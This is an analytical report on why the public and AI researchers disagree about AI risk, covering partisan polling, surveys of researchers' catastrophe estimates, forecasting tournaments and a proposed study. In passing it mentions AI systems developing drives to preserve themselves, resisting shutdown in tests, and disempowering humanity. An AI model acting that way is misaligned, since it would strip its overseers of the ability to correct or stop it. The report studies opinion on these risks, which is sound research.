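In several 2026 polls, Democrats were clearly more negative about AI than Republicans. In an April poll for Fox News, 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). In September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The same month, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious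 (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

None of these polls repeated Pew's question, so some of the apparent change may come from the wording. In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin–Madison team surveyed 2,519 adults and found almost no party difference, with 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans rating AI as highly risky for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is not a polarized issue. The parties may have moved apart over the following year, or the wording "risky for society" may produce a smaller party gap than "very serious" does.

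### Companies, jobs, regulation and catastrophe

The effect of the choice of question is easier to see when the same people answer several questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results by party for 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026.

| Percent giving each answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
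| AI will be bad for the environment | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Would oppose new data centers in their area | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| AI will be bad for education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| AI will be bad for the country overall | 41 | 36 | 5 |

Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The 5-point gap on AI's overall effect could be due to chance, but the gaps on regulation, the environment and jobs are too wide to be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about medical research in an earlier wave, and 57 percent of each party expected AI to do good in that area.

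The parties differ most on two subjects that divided them long before AI. A Democrat who says the government has regulated AI too little may think the same about many other industries. Even so, majorities of both parties said there was too little regulation of AI, and fewer than one in ten in either party said there was too much.

Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers. But Democrats are more likely to expect AI to harm jobs, and 35 percent of them worried about losing their own job or some of their hours, compared with 21 percent of Republicans. Age may explain part of this difference in personal worry, since Democrats do better among younger voters and most people over 65 have stopped working.

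Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who asked whether AI would raise or lower prices and whether it would help or replace workers. People's answers tended to match their politics, and those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt. Dolan suggests that voters adopt their leaders' views on AI, but a single survey can't show whether the leaders' views came first.

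Opinions of AI companies have also become more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports on the annual Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, in which OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which the poll first included in 2026, was only 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's smaller gap is roughly what we would expect if voters take cues from leaders, because the company missed out on the Republican goodwill that other AI companies gained. But without an earlier score for Anthropic, we can't tell whether the dispute changed anyone's opinion.

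Trust in AI regulators partly reflects who is in power. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center, while 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift by February 2026, when Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI.

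None of these questions is directly about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The closest is whether the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and Labow reports that the parties largely agreed on this. Someone could want human control because they fear extinction or because a chatbot gave them bad advice, so the answers don't show whether the parties agree about catastrophe.

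### What people know about AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Students who got ten more questions right scored about half a point lower on this scale.

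Tully and colleagues think AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, and that this awe makes them want to use it. They expect this mainly for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. In another study, people who knew more about AI were more inclined to use it for tasks that didn't seem to need those qualities.

In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less were slightly more willing to use AI, but also more afraid of its effect on humanity. The published statistics imply weak correlations with knowledge, about −0.07 for willingness and −0.11 for fear. Whether knowledge goes with more or less caution therefore depends on whether researchers ask about using AI or about fearing it.

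Differences by education also depend on the question asked. In the Wisconsin survey, 48 percent of people with a high school education or less and 48 percent of college graduates rated AI as highly risky for society. But support for federal funding of AI research was 35 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second. Graduates were also somewhat more likely to expect AI to benefit society. This fits the finding in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* that more educated people are generally more positive about AI.

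These figures compare parties or levels of education, but not both together, so the party gap could still vary with education. Suppose 43 percent of less educated Democrats and 53 percent of more educated Democrats rate AI as highly risky, while the figures for Republicans are 53 and 43 percent. If the four groups are equal in size, both parties and both levels of education average 48 percent, and the averages show no division. Nothing suggests such a pattern in the Wisconsin data. But it could easily arise while the parties are switching positions on AI risk, if the people who follow politics most closely are also more educated and switch first.

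*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on how people want AI regulated, collected data that researchers could use to check whether the left and right disagree more about regulation among people who know more about AI. It placed people on a left-right scale using three questions about economic policy, and counted them as highly knowledgeable if they answered three factual questions about AI correctly. Three questions can separate people only roughly, but the data would allow a first test.

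### Biased reading without party loyalty

People can misread evidence about AI even if their party has no position on it. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports an experiment in which Germans read tables like the one about skin cream. One table used the same four numbers for test drives, with 84 percent of drives in self-driving cars free of dangerous incidents, compared with 75 percent in conventional cars. Some participants saw the numbers swapped, and others saw the cars labelled only "A" and "B".

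The other problems compared AI with clerks who issue parking permits and with psychiatrists who predict whether prisoners will reoffend. The first study had 1,692 participants and the second had 2,464.

People's general attitudes to AI affected how well they read the tables. On parking permits, compared with people who saw neutral labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer if their attitude strongly favoured it, and more than 20 points less likely if their attitude strongly opposed it. The effect was similar for cars, but on reoffending it appeared only when the correct answer was unwelcome. Whether people wanted stricter regulation of AI had a smaller and less consistent effect.

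Prior belief could explain the result, as in the gun control experiment, because the attitude scale covers worries that AI makes errors. Hemesath and Tepe adjusted for education but didn't test whether the bias was larger among educated people, so their results don't show whether skill increases the bias.

Earlier research found that people's left-right position explained little about how they wanted AI regulated. Hemesath and Tepe suggest this may be because political leaders had said little about the issue, which left voters without cues to follow. If so, people's attitudes to AI were already strong enough to bias their reading before the issue became partisan.

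### What to look for if the parties split

American leaders have not yet divided along party lines over AI. Tech Brew reports that 99 senators voted down a proposal in 2025 to limit the states' power to regulate AI, and that populist Republicans disagree with their party's allies in Silicon Valley. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent of voters in September 2026 preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI, so a party that openly opposed such rules would risk losing votes.

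Voters don't clearly associate the issue with one party either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. But in the Fox News poll in April, slightly more chose Democrats. In the poll that Labow describes, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party.

If the parties take opposite sides, the elite-cue explanation predicts that the partisan gap will open first among people who follow politics closely, whatever their numeracy or knowledge of AI. The theory of identity-protective cognition predicts that the gap will be widest among people with the most knowledge and reasoning skill, even if they follow politics no more closely than others.

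Kahan's theory also suggests which side each group might take, since it holds that people who value social rank and self-reliance tend to dismiss dangers from industry. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, based on a survey of 3,524 American adults, found that individualism and egalitarianism, which resemble his worldview scales, influence attitudes to AI. Republicans' greater worry in 2021 and 2023 doesn't fit Kahan's theory well, but their recent shift fits it better. A question about AI in daily life may not have made people think of industry, though.

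Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI is the best one for detecting a change, because its wording has stayed the same since 2021 and Pew often surveys about 5,000 people. Pew could report the answers by party and education together, as it already does for climate change. To separate the explanations, it would also need to measure numeracy, attention to politics and knowledge of AI, the last with a quiz that leaves out disputed claims about danger.

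The Annenberg survey could show whether people's party or their opinion of AI changed first, because 1,241 people answered both of its 2026 waves. But its sample is small for measuring how the party gap varies with knowledge. Only about 120 Democrats and 145 Republicans in the summer wave had heard little or nothing about AI, so the difference between the party gap among them and the gap among everyone else would have a margin of error of about 18 points. In a Pew survey of 5,000 people split into four equal groups, the margin would be about 7 points. The Annenberg sample could probably detect a gap that widens by 27 points, as the one on climate change does with education, but it could easily miss the start of such a pattern.

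## AI researchers and the risk of catastrophe

AI researchers have clearly split over the risk of an AI catastrophe, while the American public has not. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. Surveys have not shown that such disagreement grows with expertise, and none has measured researchers' group loyalties well enough to test for identity protection. The indirect evidence fits rational divergence somewhat better than identity protection.

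### The spread of estimates

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

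At least half of them therefore answered 5 percent or less, and the more worried half must have averaged between 27 and 32 percent for the mean to be so high. But the median and mean can't show whether there are two camps. Both invented groups below have 100 members, a median of 5 percent and a mean of about 16 percent.

| Estimated risk | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
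| Two camps | 0 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| One range with a long tail | 24 | 30 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and critics suspected that worried people were more likely to answer. The Scientific American headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up their complaint. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. So an excess of worried respondents probably doesn't explain the median, although it could have raised the mean, which depends heavily on the highest answers.

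The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures, from May and June 2026. They come from LEAP, the institute's regular panel of AI experts, which also includes superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The paper defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the experts' median estimates of the chance that AI causes one.

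| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined, so two experts who seem to disagree may only be using the word differently. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a survey of 272 experts who saw a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. That survey looked only to 2030, but MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe. On the LEAP panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

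### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field's survey is the most direct attempt to explain the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large machine learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. The 111 participants rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

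The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we could always turn it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters of opinions don't require two separate groups of people, because the answers would be correlated in the same way if most researchers were in the middle of a single range from relaxed to alarmed.

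The next table shows average agreement by type of work.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
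| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their averages are all exact sevenths, so the averages seem to be based on only seven people. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14.

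Sixty-three percent of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain control. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the term for methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew this term well, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

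Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which is a version of the deficit account. But the result is an average effect of one kind of topic knowledge, not a gap that widens with expertise.

To look for a widening gap, we would need two groups defined by something other than their opinions on AI, such as company employees and academics. We can't use Field's clusters because they are defined by the opinions we want to explain.

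Selection could also produce the correlation without knowledge having any effect. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, and they learn the vocabulary as they do so. The seven safety researchers could account for most of the correlation by themselves. Their average on whether risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. Suppose they also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, measured from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1.3. If they were 8 percent of the sample, the correlation would be

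−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.5 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.20

where 1.19 is the standard deviation of answers to the statement. This holds even if familiarity made no difference at all among academics and industry researchers.

Familiarity with these terms also partly reflects which community someone belongs to. Worried researchers coined several of them, and a sceptic could know the arguments well without having met the names. But when Field asked about ordinary machine learning, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with its concepts. Each side may therefore know more about the subject that supports its view.

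Field also ran a small experiment, which avoids the selection problem. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With about 20 readers per text and less than five minutes of reading, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

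Other surveys give less reason to link familiarity with worry. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent. That comparison is rough, because many people choose 5 percent as a round number, and two groups can have the same median even if their highest answers differ.

Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares leads an institute that warns of extinction from AI. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who didn't. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the arguments raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The experts had presumably heard most of the arguments before, so this doesn't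 show that they were stubborn. Even before the talk, the audience was far more worried than AI researchers in general, so it doesn't represent the profession well.

### Identity in a research field

An AI researcher's identity is less obvious than a voter's party. It could be loyalty to an employer, or to a research community whose members read and cite each other's work. It could also be a career investment in one answer, such as company shares or years of published warnings, or it could be politics. These loyalties can conflict. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company is paid to help build AI, but most of their friends may fear it.

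Existing surveys of AI researchers measure little of the social pressure that might shape their views on catastrophe. Field asked respondents about their type of work. AI Impacts compared researchers in industry and academia and found a median risk estimate of at least 5 percent in both groups, so working in industry doesn't seem to make the typical researcher dismiss the danger. Neither survey measured how attached respondents were to a group or what they would lose by changing their minds.

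Politics matters most in many of the earlier cases, but there is little to say about it here. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers whether AI systems would ever have feelings or perceptions of their own. Their main results compare researchers with the American public, not left-leaning researchers with right-leaning ones.

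The median researcher gave a 70 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2100, but the answers had a standard deviation of 34 points. Researchers disagreed this widely even though the question has much less established camps than the one about catastrophe. Loyalty to a camp therefore isn't needed to explain wide disagreement about AI in 2100.

Field's data allow a rough version of one test described earlier, which is whether people's views on unrelated questions correlate. The statements about goals, off switches and catastrophe don't suit this test because they are logically connected. Someone who thinks AI will have no goals has little reason to expect it to resist being turned off. The statement that some AIs deserve moral concern is a better choice, since a system could matter morally without being dangerous. Field found that answers to it had little correlation with answers to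 the others, which counts mildly against identity protection. However, Field also says that support for it was similar across groups, although the seven safety researchers agreed with it about a point more than academics and industry researchers did.

The industry researchers were more inclined than others to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they were also the firmest in rejecting the claim that safety work wastes time. Their answers therefore don't look like a defence of their employers. Both results are uncertain because they rest on only 14 people.

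### Forecasters and experts argue it out

Putting opponents in the same discussion can show whether they disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed the risk together. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, so the project doesn't show how common each view is.

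Months of discussion brought the participants little closer to agreement. They then looked for questions that would be answered soon and would do the most to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow their 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. If both sides think the next few years will reveal little about the danger, they can keep disagreeing without ignoring any evidence, but there will also be few chances to tell whether either side is ignoring it.

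The two groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered a longer period and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned group a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon disaster might come and how complete it would be. The definition for 2100 covered only extinction or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive but powerless might not have met that definition, although it would have counted as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey.

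The experts knew more about the topic, while the superforecasters had more practice at judging probabilities. Each group also had a professional reason to trust its own methods, so the study can't separate the effects of knowledge, practice and loyalty to those methods.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a larger forecasting tournament that rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Superforecasters again gave much lower estimates of the risk than the experts did. Across both groups, estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million or less at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th, excluding a few people who said zero.

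The institute published the first accuracy scores in September 2025, but scores on early questions can't settle who is right about 2100.

Checking forecasts can still test the narrower suspicion that worried people exaggerate AI's progress to fit their fears. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked the forecasts of a different group, three quarters of whom saw a more than 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly close to the results. This doesn't support the suspicion, at least over one year, but it also doesn't show whether the group exaggerated the danger.

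### What opponents disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disagreement in what people say in public. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many scientists and company founders. They also used the models to divide each argument into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified the premises at the root of each disagreement.

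| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both appeared on the podcast, agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction is unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with other AI systems helping to stop the dangerous ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure. Across all the speakers, optimists tended to say that engineers design AI and can leave out dangerous drives, while pessimists expected such drives to emerge whatever the engineers intended.

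Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that speakers' stated reasons may differ from their real ones. Speakers left many of their values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5 percent of the value premises from the rest of the argument. The figures for values are therefore the least reliable.

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition seems to predict this pattern, though Koçak and colleagues think accounts based on cultural worldviews and moral values would not. The theory is about disagreements over facts and causes. A person protecting an identity would rarely say so, and would argue about mechanisms and forecasts, as the podcast guests do.

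On climate change, partisans dispute even whether warming has happened. Opponents in the AI debate mostly agree about the present and disagree about the future, where there is less evidence to settle the matter. This is better evidence of rational divergence, though it is also compatible with people siding with their group only where nobody can easily prove them wrong.

### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

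The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. AI improved quickly between the two surveys, so people's responses to the new evidence could help distinguish the explanations. Respondents estimated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

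| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Seventy-four percent of people changed their answers by no more than one point. But both groups moved in the same direction, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, moved further, which halved the gap. Identity protection would have led the superforecasters to resist this evidence. The question was about the size of AI's effects, though, and a sceptic can more easily agree that AI will be important than that it will be deadly.

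The same survey provides a small check on accuracy. Experts and superforecasters both expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had reached three hours and six minutes. Both groups probably underestimated progress by similar amounts, so the error doesn't seem to come from loyalty to either side.

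Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 percent chance of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 percent. A general reluctance to believe bad news about AI therefore doesn't explain their low estimates of extinction risk.

Alarm appears to have grown later in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for the means to slow the automation of AI research if that becomes necessary. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *AI researchers sound alarm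 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

None of this shows how many sceptics changed their minds. Worried people have more reason to sign statements, and someone can want a slower pace without expecting a catastrophe. The panel comparison ended in May, so it can't show how experts responded to later incidents involving AI agents. To find out, the institute would have to ask the same people its question about catastrophe again and report the results separately for those who began with high estimates and those who began with low ones.

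### The best case for each explanation

People who build AI may judge its risks in ways that protect their identity. Companies pay them well, often partly in shares, and their colleagues admire them for making systems more capable, so it would be painful to believe that this work might kill everyone. A researcher can avoid the thought without lying, by checking alarming arguments more carefully than reassuring ones. Anyone who comes to believe it may leave, so those who remain are more likely to agree with each other. In Field's survey, people who wanted human-level AI soon tended to agree that we could always turn it off, with an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Hope could be shaping their beliefs, but people who are confident that AI can be turned off also have good reason to want it sooner.

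People who warn about AI have similar incentives. Their jobs and grants depend on the danger being serious, and many of their friends and co-authors share their fears. Someone who has predicted disaster for years would find it embarrassing to say that the problem looks manageable. Those who leave a company in protest give up income but gain respect among people they care about. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to AI safety. A resignation like this shows that the person is sincere, but their reasoning can still be biased.

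The July statement fits poorly with the simplest version of this account, because more than a thousand people publicly described their own industry's work as a possible danger. It doesn't refute that version, since a slowdown that binds every company could leave each one's position intact. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raises the question of whether company leaders who call for a slowdown want safety or an advantage.

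The first reason to think the divergence could be rational is that researchers lack feedback about the risk. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and both sides expected the years so far to pass without one, except for anyone who predicted a catastrophe by now. Even safety tests may not settle the disagreement, because a pass can reassure one careful reader and alarm another, as in the earlier example.

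Without direct experience of advanced AI, people have to compare it with something else, and their choice of comparison can determine their estimate of the risk. Suppose one researcher treats it as another powerful technology and counts 200 past technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. A simple rule for estimating the probability of rare events is to add one to the number of disasters, add two to the number of cases, and divide the first by the second. This gives 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. Another researcher treats advanced AI as the arrival of a more capable competitor and counts ten such encounters in history, three of which destroyed the weaker side. The same rule gives 4/12, or 33 percent. These counts are invented, but they show how two people could apply the same method to accurate history and get estimates more than 60 times apart. The two comparisons closely match Field's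 tool and agent views.

Someone who accepted the LEAP panel's median estimates for both scenarios would put the risk by 2100 at 2 percent if sure of slow AI progress and at 10 percent if sure of rapid progress. Different expectations about speed could therefore account for a fivefold difference, but the gap in the adversarial collaboration was 170-fold. Most of that gap must have other sources, such as different beliefs about whether people could keep control of AI.

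Even so, someone could choose a comparison for AI out of loyalty to their group. Every day, an engineer works with AI as a tool and a safety researcher imagines it as an opponent, so the comparison each draws from experience will also seem natural to their colleagues. Group pressure would therefore lead each of them to the same comparison as experience would.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' answers may reflect the loyalties of the people whose writing they learned from and of the developers who trained them further, even though the models seem to have no group of their own to please.

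### A study that could separate them

A decisive study would need to measure researchers' loyalties and knowledge separately, and then give them evidence that they can't explain away using their existing beliefs. It could recruit about 1,000 people, half of whom build AI systems at companies and half of whom study AI's dangers. The organisers should choose them at random from staff lists and publication records, and pay them enough that uninterested people also take part.

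Participants would report their employer, shareholdings, politics, closest professional friends and what they would lose by changing their minds. They would then take one quiz on machine learning and another on safety research. Both camps would have to approve the answers in advance, so that nobody could lose a point for holding a disputed opinion.

The main test would adapt Thaler's experiment on political news. Each person would guess 12 numbers, such as how often a model tried to avoid shutdown in a test. They would then judge whether to trust messages saying that the true numbers were higher or lower than they guessed. Half of the messages would be alarming and half reassuring. If builders trusted reassuring messages more and safety researchers trusted alarming ones more, both groups would be showing bias.

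The organisers could then compare this bias between the more and less knowledgeable halves of the sample. Suppose ratings of a single message have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and people's true biases have a standard deviation of 10. With six messages of each kind, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a bias of 12 points in the more knowledgeable half from a bias of 6 in the other.

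The study should also follow participants for two years. At the start, they would say how likely various test results and incidents would be if the risk of catastrophe were high, and if it were low. After each event, the organisers could work out how far each person's estimate of the risk ought to move and compare that with how far it actually moved.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| More bias among the knowledgeable, mainly those with strong group ties | Identity-protective cognition that grows with expertise |
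| Similar bias at every level of knowledge | Loyalty or wishful thinking, but no added effect of expertise |
| No bias, and estimates move as people said they should | Rational divergence |
| No bias, but estimates move too little on every subject | Ordinary mistakes in updating |

A builder might give a biased answer out of hope that AI will cure diseases, without caring what colleagues think, so bias alone wouldn't prove loyalty. To separate hope from loyalty, the study would have to compare builders with similar hopes but different ties to their employers. Safety researchers at AI companies would be especially useful to study, because they may face opposite pressures from their employer and their research community.
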